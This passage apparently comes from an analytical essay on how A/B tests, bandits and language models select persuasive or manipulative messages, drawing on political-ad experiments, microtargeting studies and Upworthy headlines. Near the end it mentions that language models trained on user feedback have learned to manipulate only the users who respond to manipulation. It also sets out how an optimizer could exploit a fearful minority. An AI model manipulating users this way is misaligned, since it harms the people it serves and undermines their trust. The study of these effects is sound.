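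*FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025) reports that, according to a lawyer on the FTC's trial team, Prime sign-ups fell whenever Amazon stopped the disputed practices, and the company quickly reversed the change. If that is accurate, Amazon kept the designs because of measured sign-ups, as a bandit would have. It doesn't show that Amazon originally found the designs through testing. The FTC's lawyers also told the jury that, by Amazon's own estimate, more than 35 million people had joined without consenting over seven years.

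Amazon settled in September 2025, so the jury never decided whether these allegations were true. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and to make cancelling as simple as joining.

We can't tell from cases like these how often testing favours deception, because the FTC investigates companies it suspects of misleading people and has no reason to bring a case when an honest version wins. The people involved also knew much more than a bandit would. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the FTC cited internal Amazon documents that often mentioned "accidental" sign-ups, and it said employees had asked executives to fix the problem.

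## How much more persuasive is a political ad chosen by experiment?

A political campaign wants to change how people vote but can't observe their votes, so the best reward available to it is usually the answer to a survey question. Tests of hundreds of American campaign videos show that some persuade better than others. But the average video moves people by only one or two points on a 100-point scale, so the gains from choosing well are small in absolute terms. A test of five videos would typically have found one that was a few tenths of a point better than average in the 2020 races, and more than a point better in the 2018 races.

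### An archive of campaigns' own tests

Swayable is an American company that tests advertisements for political campaigns. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 video ads from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Every video was meant to raise support for a Democratic candidate, lower support for a Republican, or both.

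The archive contains every Swayable experiment of this type, whatever its result. Such complete archives are rare because campaigns usually keep their tests private. They may hide failures out of embarrassment or successes to keep them from opponents, and researchers often don't bother to publish null results. A collection of published tests would therefore probably exaggerate how much ads differ. Three of the eight authors worked for Swayable and a fourth had worked there in 2020, but their agreement with the company let them publish whatever they found.

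A typical test had four steps:

1. A campaign uploaded several videos and chose whether to test them on the whole country or on particular states.
2. Swayable recruited people online and asked about their age, education, party and so on. (In 2018 these questions came at the end.)
3. It randomly showed each person one of the campaign's videos or a placebo, which was a public service video on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving.
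4. Each person then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favourably they felt towards the candidate, or both.

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. An ad's effect is the average answer of the people who saw it minus the placebo group's average. Since the placebo group also took the survey and watched a video, the difference should come from the ad's content.

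Swayable's software changed how likely people were to be shown each video as answers came in, but only to keep the groups at their planned sizes. The experiments were therefore closer to A/B tests than to bandits. A bandit rewarded for stated support would have favoured the same videos that scored best in these tests.

### Separating real differences from noise

A single test can rarely prove that one ad is better than another. If we assume that people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the rule of thumb for test sizes implies that reliably detecting a half-point difference would take 57,600 people per ad. Swayable's tests averaged between 348 and 717 people per ad, and one 2018 test of four ads had only 34 per ad.

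Hundreds of ads together can still show how much true effects vary. With 348 people per ad and the same standard deviation, chance alone would give the measured effects a spread of about 1.6 points, even if every ad worked equally well. If the measured effects actually had a spread of 1.7 points, the true effects would account for the rest:

$$\tau=\sqrt{1.7^2-1.6^2}\approx0.57$$

Hewitt and colleagues used a more careful version of this subtraction, called a random-effects meta-analysis. It gives more weight to ads with more respondents. It also accounts for the placebo group that all the ads in a test share, since an unusual placebo group shifts all their measured effects together. In tests on simulated ads with identical effects, the method wrongly detected differences about 5 percent of the time, which is the expected rate.

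These are the results for stated vote choice, in points:

| Elections | Ads | People per ad | Average effect | Spread of true effects | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 137 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 189 | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | 292 | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread in the text from 1.5 to 1.4, the figure already in the article's table.

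On average, the spread is about half the size of the average effect, so an ad that works 50 percent better than average is not unusual. The evidence is weaker for the 2020 races below the presidency, such as those for the Senate, where the interval reaches zero and the data are just about compatible with all the ads working equally well. Ads differed more in how they changed people's feelings about a candidate, with spreads of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.44 points in the three sets of elections, all clearly above zero.

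Effects may have been larger in 2018 because many of that year's tests concerned candidates whom respondents hardly knew, so one video could tell them a lot. By 2020 most Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump. The 2018 average is also less certain, because people in the placebo group skipped questions 5 to 10 percentage points more often than people who saw ads. They probably didn't recognize the candidates' names. This affects the estimated spread between ads less, since people who saw different ads skipped questions at similar rates.

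### Choosing one of five ads

Suppose that a campaign for the Senate in 2020 tests five ads on 1,000 people each and runs the one with the best result. Take the average effect as 1.2 points, the spread as 0.5 and the standard deviation of answers as 30. The sampling error is then 30/√1,000, or about 0.95 points, and m₅, the average lead of the best of five, is 1.16. The formula for the gain from selection gives

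$$1.16\times\frac{0.5^2}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.95^2}}\approx0.27$$

The chosen ad therefore has an average effect of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 for an ad picked at random. A campaign that knew the true effects would get about 1.8 points. The test picks the best of the five only about 40 percent of the time, twice as often as chance, and it picks an ad that is worse than average more than a quarter of the time.

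The same calculation for all three sets of elections gives:

| Elections | Average ad | Chosen ad, as measured | Chosen ad, true effect | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In the presidential race, the chosen ad would seem more than twice as effective as the average ad, but it would really be about an eighth more effective. In 2018, the real advantage would be more than half, because the ads differed more in effectiveness, so the same amount of noise mattered less.

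These numbers depend more on the spread than on any other assumption. For the 2020 races below the presidency, any spread from 0 to 0.85 points fits the data, so the chosen ad's effect could be anywhere from 1.2 to about 1.9 points. The spreads in the table also include differences between tests, but a campaign chooses only among the ads in its own test. When Hewitt and colleagues compared only ads in the same experiment, the spreads fell to 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which lowers the gains a little.

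The noise may be smaller than in the example, because in 2020 the researchers could adjust for each person's party and opinion of Trump, both of which predict votes well. If that cut the standard deviation from 30 to 20, the chosen ad would average about 1.6 points. Testing more ads on the same 5,000 people wouldn't increase the gain, which stays at 0.27 with ten ads and 500 people each.

A gain of 0.27 points is far smaller than the effects of page design. The mild dark pattern that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Their design made an offer harder to refuse, whereas a political ad has to change somebody's mind about a candidate they may have been hearing about for years.

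### From a survey answer to a vote

In these surveys, the researchers showed people a video, questioned them straight away, and left out anyone who failed an attention check. Voters at home may ignore an ad, and they have weeks to forget it or see the other side's reply, so surveys greatly overstate the effect on real votes. Some respondents may also have guessed the survey's purpose and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

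Such exaggeration doesn't necessarily lead to choosing the wrong ad. If a survey inflates every ad's effect in the same proportion, the best ad in the survey is still the best ad on television. But some ads might work only on people who have to watch them, and others might have an effect that fades by the next morning, which a test based on immediate answers can't detect. Checking directly whether the survey picks the best ad would require measuring many ads in real campaigns, which is very expensive.

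There is better evidence that ad rankings last. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed data from several recent articles that tested ads about policies and retested them six months later. Ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. Both tests used surveys, so the results support the stability of the rankings but not their accuracy outside surveys.

The archive also covers only one side of American politics, and Republican ads may differ from one another more or less than these do. Campaigns had paid to produce every video in the archive, so the results don't cover ideas that staff rejected at the script stage, including any they rejected as too dishonest.

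### Did angry ads do better?

Research assistants rated the videos on 30 features, including tone, emotion, the type of speaker and several standard propaganda techniques. Three assistants rated each 2018 video and two rated each 2020 video. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether ads with a given feature had larger effects.

The study's *Online Appendix* (2024) contains the estimates. This table gives some of those for vote choice, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

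| Feature | 2018 | 2020, below the presidency | 2020, presidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +3.0* | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Enthusiasm | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Positive tone | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.7* |
| Calling the opponent names | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Testimonial for the candidate | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Explicit request to vote for the candidate | +1.9* | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Facts about the candidate | +1.4 | +1.0* | −0.2 |
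| Facts about policy | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5* |

No row has an asterisk in more than one column. Based on the 2018 results, a consultant would have recommended angry ads that explicitly asked for votes, but in 2020 neither feature made a clear difference to vote choice. Explicit requests for votes were associated with larger effects on feelings about the candidate in 2018, but with smaller effects in the 2020 races below the presidency.

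Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Counting both outcomes and all three sets of elections, the researchers tested 166 combinations, and about a fifth were statistically significant, compared with the one in twenty expected if no feature mattered. Some features therefore seem to have mattered in particular elections, but not reliably from one to the next. That is plausible, because the effect of an ad about a candidate's record may depend on whether the opponent has just attacked that record.

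The 3.0-point result for anger in 2018 is larger than the average effect of an ad that year. But the raters hardly agreed on which ads were angry. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, their combined ratings of anger scored 0.26 in 2018 and 0.46 in 2020, compared with at least 0.9 for positive tone. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only ads in the same experiment, which is the comparison that matters for an optimizer. With fewer ads to compare, though, they could have missed a real advantage. In 2020, anger was also associated with a gain of 1.0 point in feelings about the candidate in races below the presidency, but with no gain in the presidential race.

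Unreliable ratings can also hide real patterns. If the raters mislabelled many ads, a real advantage for angry ads would look smaller than it was, so the evidence doesn't rule out that anger sometimes helps. But it does count against a general rule that angry ads win, because even features that raters could identify easily, such as positive tone, had inconsistent effects.

Only one feature gave a consistent result, and only for feelings about the candidate, not for vote choice. The assistants rated how "pushy" each 2020 ad was, meaning how aggressively and openly it told viewers what to do or think, which is almost the opposite of covert influence. Pushier ads improved feelings about the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, although campaign staff had worried that viewers would resist them. The raters found pushiness hard to judge, and agreement between individual raters was only 0.22,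 a figure that the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* also corrects slightly.

Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in the ads' effects on vote choice, depending on the elections. The article first gave the upper figure as 32 percent. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful share. The 39 percent comes from the 2020 races below the presidency, where it isn't certain that the ads differed in effect at all. In the presidential race, which had the most data, the features explained none of the variation.

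Published theories of persuasion may do better on other subjects. *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages* tested the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change on 13,544 Americans, and six had significant effects on several outcomes. Earlier replications in the same project found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies worked.

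The 30 features did not include whether an ad was true. Name-calling, the feature closest to an unfair tactic, made no clear difference to vote choice, but a campaign can call its opponent corrupt accurately or falsely. We therefore can't tell from the archive whether misleading ads persuade better than honest ones. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, objects to the habit of treating persuasion as manipulation, because campaigning is a core part of democracy and the habit insults voters who change their minds. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score in a persuasion test as a sign of trickery.

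### Could a professional have picked the winner?

If experienced campaigners could recognize the most persuasive message, a simple optimizer would add little. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. The researchers gathered 172 written messages from real campaigning, such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The messages covered 21 issues, including legalizing marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), one message for legalizing marijuana simply cited a Gallup poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported it.

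To measure how well the messages worked, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. Next they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 91 percent were directly involved in developing messages.

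Practitioners and members of the public both predicted barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

Some of the practitioners' apparent failure may come from noise in the measurements. The survey produced 67,215 answers, or at most about 390 per message. Suppose the messages' true effects varied as little as those of the 2020 ads, with a spread of 0.5 points, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 30. Then even somebody who knew every true effect would agree with the survey only about 60 percent of the time on which of two messages was better. If the messages differed more than that, noise would explain less of the failure. Noise can't explain why the practitioners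 did no better than the public, since both groups were predicting the same results.

Experts have done better in other fields. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and practitioners of behavioural science were more accurate than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at predicting which interventions would work best, and academics at predicting which would work worst.

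Trial and error can therefore find persuasive political messages that professionals miss. It doesn't need a theory of why a message works, and the theories professionals rely on seem to help little here. But working without a theory also makes the results harder to oversee. If campaign staff can't predict which message will persuade people, they may not understand afterwards why the winner did.

### A bandit chooses ballot wording

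*Adaptive Experimental Design* (Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, 2021) used an actual bandit to test political wording. In June 2018, the researchers asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, whether they would vote for two ballot measures. One would raise the minimum wage, and the other was a "right-to-work" law, which forbids contracts that make workers join or pay a union. The researchers adapted ten versions of the first measure and eight of the second from real proposals in American states.

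The experiment ran for ten days. Each day, Thompson sampling used the answers from earlier days to assign versions to about 90 percent of the people. The other 10 percent had an equal chance of seeing any version. A "yes" counted as a reward of 1.

For the minimum wage, the bandit found no clear winner. Eight of the ten versions got at least 80 percent support, and the leading version ended with only a 22 percent probability of being the best. For the right-to-work law, one proposal took an early lead. It began by promising everyone due process (fair legal procedures) before they could lose "life, liberty, or property", and mentioned unions only after that. Of the 1,000 people, 803 saw one of its two versions, which differed only in whether they called the measure a constitutional amendment. About 93 percent of those 803 said they would vote for it.

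The researchers suggest that the opening may have made this proposal more appealing than others that mentioned unions first. Some people would call that manipulative, because the US Constitution already guarantees due process. The opening therefore changes little in law, but it lets voters approve of a familiar right before they reach the disputed part. However, voters could read the whole text, and nothing in it was false. The bandit had no information about the Constitution or what Americans revere, but it could still select this wording because it was in the pool.

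By favoring the leading version, the bandit also made the result harder to prove. That left 197 people for the other six versions, about 33 each, so the estimates of their support were uncertain. A test of whether wording mattered at all was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), even though the bandit gave the leading version a 91 percent probability of being the best.

Offer-Westort and colleagues also ran simulations to find out when a bandit beats an even split. Each simulated experiment had nine versions and 1,000 people, in ten batches. The table shows how often each method identified the best version:

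| Success rates of the nine versions | Thompson sampling | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, eight at 10% | 97% | 91% |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 72% | 64% |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19% | 18% |

A bandit helps most when there are a few strong candidates to concentrate on. Political ads are more like the bottom row, because their true effects differ little compared with the noise. In the example with five ads, doubling the number of people who saw each one would raise the chosen ad's average effect only from about 1.47 points to 1.55. Adaptive allocation might achieve a similar improvement with the original 5,000 people, but couldn't do much better.

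Changes in opinion during a test can mislead a bandit, just as changes in readers' habits during the day can. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* suggests assigning some people evenly across the versions in every period, as the ballot study did, and weighting each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of seeing that version. For example, if someone had a 5 percent chance of seeing the version they saw, their answer counts 20 times. This removes the bias, but a few heavily weighted answers can make the estimates very noisy.

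Measuring an ad's effect also requires a comparison with people who didn't see it, and an ordinary bandit would soon stop assigning people to a placebo that performed badly. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore designed a version of Thompson sampling that keeps the control group about as large as the leading group. They used it to compare six treatments for getting Republicans and Democrats to answer factual questions about the economy correctly, with a correct answer as the bandit's reward. Entering people in a lottery for an Amazon gift card won in both parties, quickly among Republicans and more slowly among Democrats.

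## How much is lost by not knowing the audience?

The gift-card lottery won among both Republicans and Democrats, so a bandit that ignored party would have chosen it too. A plain bandit loses something only when different groups respond best to different messages. How much it loses depends on how much the groups' responses differ and how much data there is on each group.

### Two groups, two messages

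Suppose that half of a site's readers belong to group A and half to group B, with these click rates:

| | Group A | Group B | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Message 2 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

A plain bandit can use only the last column, so it settles on message 1. A bandit given each reader's group would show message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B. Its average click rate would be 2.6 percent, so it would get 30 percent more clicks than the plain bandit.

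If we swap group B's two rates, both groups prefer message 1. Showing everyone message 1 then gets an overall rate of 2.6 percent, and knowing which group each person belongs to would not raise it.

The gain from targeting is the average of each group's best rate minus the best average rate:

$$G=\sum_g w_g\,\max_k p_{gk}\;-\;\max_k\sum_g w_g\,p_{gk}$$

Here w_g is group g's share of the audience and p_gk is that group's click rate for message k. In the table, G is (0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.2) − 2.0, or 0.6 percentage points.

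Targeting may not be worthwhile even when groups respond very differently. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, imagine a company that texts its customers one of two messages. In one version, customers spend 24.5 on average after message A and 26.5 after message B, but those with the highest incomes spend more after A. Matching messages to incomes raises the average to 26.9. In the other version, income matters just as much, but customers average 31.5 after B and only 19.5 after A, and matching adds nothing because almost everyone spends more after B.

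The normal distribution used earlier gives a rough idea of how much a plain bandit can lose. Take two groups of equal size, and let ρ be the correlation between their true click rates for the same headlines. It is 1 if the groups agree completely, 0 if their preferences are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the rates have a spread of τ within each group, a headline's average over both groups has a smaller spread, τ√((1 + ρ)/2). With no noise, choosing the best of k headlines for each group separately gains m_k × τ, and choosing one headline for everybody gains m_k × τ√((1 + ρ)/2). The plain bandit therefore keeps this much of the gain:

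| Correlation between the groups | Share of the targeted gain that a plain bandit keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0 | 71% |
| −0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 0% |

Even when the groups' preferences are unrelated, the plain bandit keeps 71 percent, because some headlines happen to do well in both.

Noise further favors the plain bandit, because dividing readers into groups leaves less data for each group. At Upworthy's scale, with four headlines and a spread of 20 percent, the winner's real gain was about 17 percent. If the site divided the same readers into two groups and picked a winner for each, the gain would fall to about 15 percent, and with ten groups it would fall to about 9 percent. With two groups, picking separately does better than picking one winner for everyone only if the correlation between the groups is below about 0.6.

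Field results vary as much as this suggests. Shchetkina and Berman analysed two large experiments that used nudges to encourage flu vaccination. Choosing a nudge for each person beat the best single nudge by 4 percent in a study at Walmart and by 18 percent in the other. The gain was larger in the second study mainly because people's responses to the same nudge varied more there. Part of that difference came from having more relevant information about the people in the second study. In an earlier study that Shchetkina and Berman review, targeting ranged from 31 percent worse to 15 percent better than one policy for everybody, depending on the data available.

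### Do voters disagree about campaign ads?

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, looked for differences between groups of voters during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they recruited a new representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people. Each person watched either a car insurance ad, as a placebo, or one of that week's campaign ads (two in some weeks). In all, they tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

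The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which chance could explain. The researchers found no clear differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between closely contested states and other states. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as ads from the campaigns. The seven ads that appeared in more than one week worked about equally well each time.

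In one partial exception, ads favouring Democratic candidates moved Democrats' ratings by 0.11 points, while ads favouring Republicans had no detectable effect on them. Republicans responded weakly to both kinds. But this wouldn't have helped Hillary Clinton's staff choose a message, because they could use only ads that favoured her. They would have needed to know whether Democrats and Republicans preferred different ads among those.

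The study is better evidence that no large group responds strongly than that all groups respond alike. When Coppock and colleagues split people by party and type of state, the spread of true effects on ratings was 0.15 points. That is three times the average effect and clearly more variation than chance would produce. For voting intentions, the article gives a p-value of 0.96, which would mean no sign of variation between groups. The *Errata* correct it to 0.0961, which is much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05.

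Theories about which message suits which group don't seem to be reliable either. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) used large survey experiments to test ideas such as rewording a message to fit a group's moral values. Results differed by issue, although some messages were many times more effective than others overall. Campaign staff may do even worse if they rely on their own reactions. Stafford suggests that young, highly political staffers mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters. A bandit instead measures the responses of the people it is trying to influence.

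### Matching ads to people by experiment

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) let data decide which ads suited which people. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes two phases:

1. More than 23,000 people took part in tests of ads about one of two policies, an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or universal basic income. Each person watched one of many video ads or, in the control group, read only basic information. A machine learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.
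2. More than 5,000 people then saw the ad the model chose for them, the ad with the best average result, a random ad, or only the basic information. The researchers varied how many personal characteristics the model could use, from one to four.

The targeted ads were about 70 percent more effective than the single best ad. Targeting by more than one characteristic, such as adding age and moral values to party, brought no further benefit. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

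Seventy percent is a large relative gain on a small effect. If the single best ad raised support for a policy by 2 points, the targeted ads would raise it by 3.4.

An optimizer needs very little information about people to get this gain. A campaign could run one plain bandit for Democrats and another for Republicans. With four ads, the two bandits would store sixteen numbers instead of the eight a single bandit stores, and none of those numbers would describe what either party's voters believe. Collecting enough responses from each group is harder, since campaigns can't observe votes.

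Some researchers match ads to personality instead. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small but consistent advantage in four studies, which it translates into 2,490 more people persuaded out of every 100,000. But people were counted as persuaded if they rated an ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which they could do without changing their minds.

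### Messages written for one person

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a pool. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked participants about their demographic traits and politics, then had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their traits. Others read a generic message, or one tailored to traits they didn't have. The table shows how far each kind moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group:

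| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Tailoring gave no overall advantage, and the generic message was clearly better on China and NATO. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one. People aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did, but the study found no such difference by gender, education or party.

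Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may have represented each group's views poorly or stereotypically. If GPT-4 guessed badly, the result is weak evidence about contextual bandits, which measure how groups respond instead of guessing. Tappin and colleagues' model may have done better because it learned from thousands of measured responses.

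Later studies give mixed results on whether personalization helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two experiments in which AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic appeals in one study but not in another, and wrongly personalized appeals did worst in both. A system that often misjudges people could therefore get worse results by personalizing than by using generic appeals. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than generic ones.

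*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. It cites a finding by Salvi and colleagues that personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent, which would turn an even chance into about 64 percent. But that figure compares GPT-4, which had demographic information about its opponents, with human debaters, so it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the model.

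There is no consensus on how much is lost by not knowing the audience. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalization. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) notes that some large studies have found microtargeting adds little to a strong generic prompt.

### Contextual bandits in the field

Knowing the audience helps much more when people are choosing what to read about. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Radziszewski and Ociepka, 2024) describes the recommender at Onet, a Polish news site with about 6 million users a month. Its plain version uses Thompson sampling to find the most popular articles and recommends them to everyone. Another groups users by reading history and runs a separate bandit for each group. A third also uses models that predict which articles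 suit the individual user and resemble the one on the page.

In live tests of the recommendations below articles, the systems scored as follows on the company's main business measure, which the paper doesn't identify:

| System | Compared with the plain bandit |
|---|---|
| Random articles | −35.2% |
| Separate bandit for each group of users | +21.6% |
| Separate bandits plus predictive models | +43.9% |

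The plain bandit, which had no information about users, did about 54 percent better than choosing articles at random. Grouping the users added another 22 percent. The results cover selected users and one part of the page, and Radziszewski and Ociepka give no margins of error.

Readers who want different articles, such as football fans and opera lovers, may well agree on which of two headlines makes a given article sound more interesting. A bandit that chooses headlines therefore probably loses less by ignoring who the reader is than one that chooses articles. It also adapts to its own site's visitors without any data on them, so harsh headlines could win on one news platform but not on another.

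*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) reports the best field test of a contextual bandit for persuasive messages. The researchers used a Facebook Messenger chatbot to look for ways to stop people sharing false claims about COVID-19. Participants saw true and false posts, received one or more interventions, then saw further posts and said which ones they would share. The reward subtracted a point for each intention to share a false post and added half a point for each intention to share a true one.

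In the first stage, a contextual version of Thompson sampling assigned 4,761 people to 40 combinations of interventions. It predicted each person's response from characteristics such as age and digital literacy, and favoured the combinations that had worked on similar people. Compared with an even split, the adaptive assignment improved results by the equivalent of a 1 percent reduction in false sharing, which could easily be due to chance. Some combinations had only 89 people, far too few to show which combinations suited which users.

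In the second stage, the researchers tested the most promising interventions on 10,531 new people. Without any intervention, people said they would share 46.6 percent of the false posts. Giving everyone a nudge to think about accuracy lowered that by 2.3 percentage points. A targeting rule learned from the first stage, which used information about each user to choose among four interventions, did no better, lowering it by 2.0 points.

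A simpler rule did better. It chose only between the nudge and Facebook's tips for spotting false news, and lowered false sharing by 3.3 points. These are the rates at which the two groups it identified would share false posts:

| Group | Share of users | With the accuracy nudge | With Facebook's tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chooses the nudge | 79% | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| Rule chooses the tips | 21% | 55.5% | 49.0% |

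These real data show the same pattern as the two-group example, although the difference in the larger group could be due to chance. The tips worked better for the smaller group, whose members were less digitally literate and more likely to share false posts. A plain bandit would have estimated that the two interventions were nearly equal overall and might have given everyone the nudge. But the researchers had not planned the simpler rule in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest that the first rule failed partly because choosing among four interventions made it too easy to mistake noise for real differences.

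### A small group can disappear in the average

If an ad moves one person in twenty by 10 points and has no effect on anyone else, its average effect is half a point. A test that reports only averages would make it look like a weak ad that works on everybody.

Most of the archives in the earlier sections couldn't reveal such a group. Upworthy's contains total views and clicks for each package but nothing about individual readers. In a typical week, Coppock and colleagues had about 250 people in each condition, including perhaps 12 from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, detecting a 10-point shift in that group's voting intentions would take about 400 of its members in each condition, or about 8,000 people overall per condition. Pooling many ads would help only if the ads affected the same people and the survey had identified those people.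 To keep the surveys short, Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* similarly criticizes research on social media for concentrating on average effects and often finding none. It cites a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular subgroups. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a message is harmless, though the hidden effects may still be small. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment on digital advertising in a presidential election and concluded that even large campaigns probably have only modest effects on which kinds of people turn out.

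A plain bandit can exploit a vulnerable minority without any data that identifies it. Suppose four headlines are each clicked by 1.5 percent of readers, except that one plays on a fear shared by 5 percent of readers, and 7.5 percent of those readers click on it. That headline's overall click rate is then 1.8 percent, 20 percent higher than the others. Like the misleading headline in the earlier example, it would win about 70 percent of tests at Upworthy's scale. If it won, the bandit would show it to everyone, including all the readers with that fear.

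Not knowing the audience protects the fearful minority only if the headline puts other readers off. If the other 95 percent clicked on it slightly less than 1.2 percent of the time, instead of 1.5, its advantage would disappear and a plain bandit would not favour it. A system that could recognize the fearful readers could still show the headline to them alone, just as language models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate only the users who respond well to it.

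## How much depends on who writes the candidates?

The headline that played on a minority's fear could win only because somebody had written it. A bandit can't write new candidates, so any understanding of what people fear or resent has to come from the writer. How manipulative the winners can be therefore depends heavily on who or what writes the candidates.

### What Upworthy's writers supplied

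According to Robertson and colleagues, Upworthy commonly required editors to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising. The average test had 4.3 headlines, so people rejected about five out of six before any reader could click on them. Writers and editors told Matias and colleagues that they tried to imagine the most influential packages possible. They had no concept of a control group, so even the losing headlines were usually attempts to attract clicks.

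Two headlines for the same story show how much a writer can contribute. One told readers that if they supported the troops, they should sacrifice 12 minutes, and 0.21 percent of viewers clicked. The other asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them, and 0.92 percent clicked. Any A/B test could detect that difference, but only after somebody thought of putting the reader in the victim's place. The harsher headline wasn't necessarily more manipulative, since the one about the troops didn't reveal what the story was about.

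### A loop that copies winners

Writers also learn from the tests. Suppose that a site's writers imitate last month's winners, so that any given trait is as common in each month's pool as it was among the previous month's winning headlines. Let the trait add 14 percent to a headline's click rate, roughly the advantage that attacks on out-groups had at Upworthy. Each test compares four headlines at Upworthy's scale, and their true click rates otherwise vary by 20 percent. If 5 percent of the headlines have the trait at the start, it spreads like this:

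| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool with the trait | 5% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 31% | 45% | 59% |

A trait that adds only 2.3 percent, as one negative word did, would grow from 5 percent to about 9 percent in the same time.

The copying requires no understanding of readers. A program could splice together random phrases from headlines that won earlier tests, and a bandit could test the results. Neither program would have a model of readers, but if deception brought clicks, the headlines would gradually become better at deceiving people. Similarly, some orchids have evolved flowers that resemble female bees closely enough that males try to mate with them, although the plant has no model of a bee.

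In practice, editors may refuse to copy a misleading headline that wins, and readers may tire of a trick once every headline uses it. Copying winners also spreads harmless traits that help headlines win, such as simple wording.

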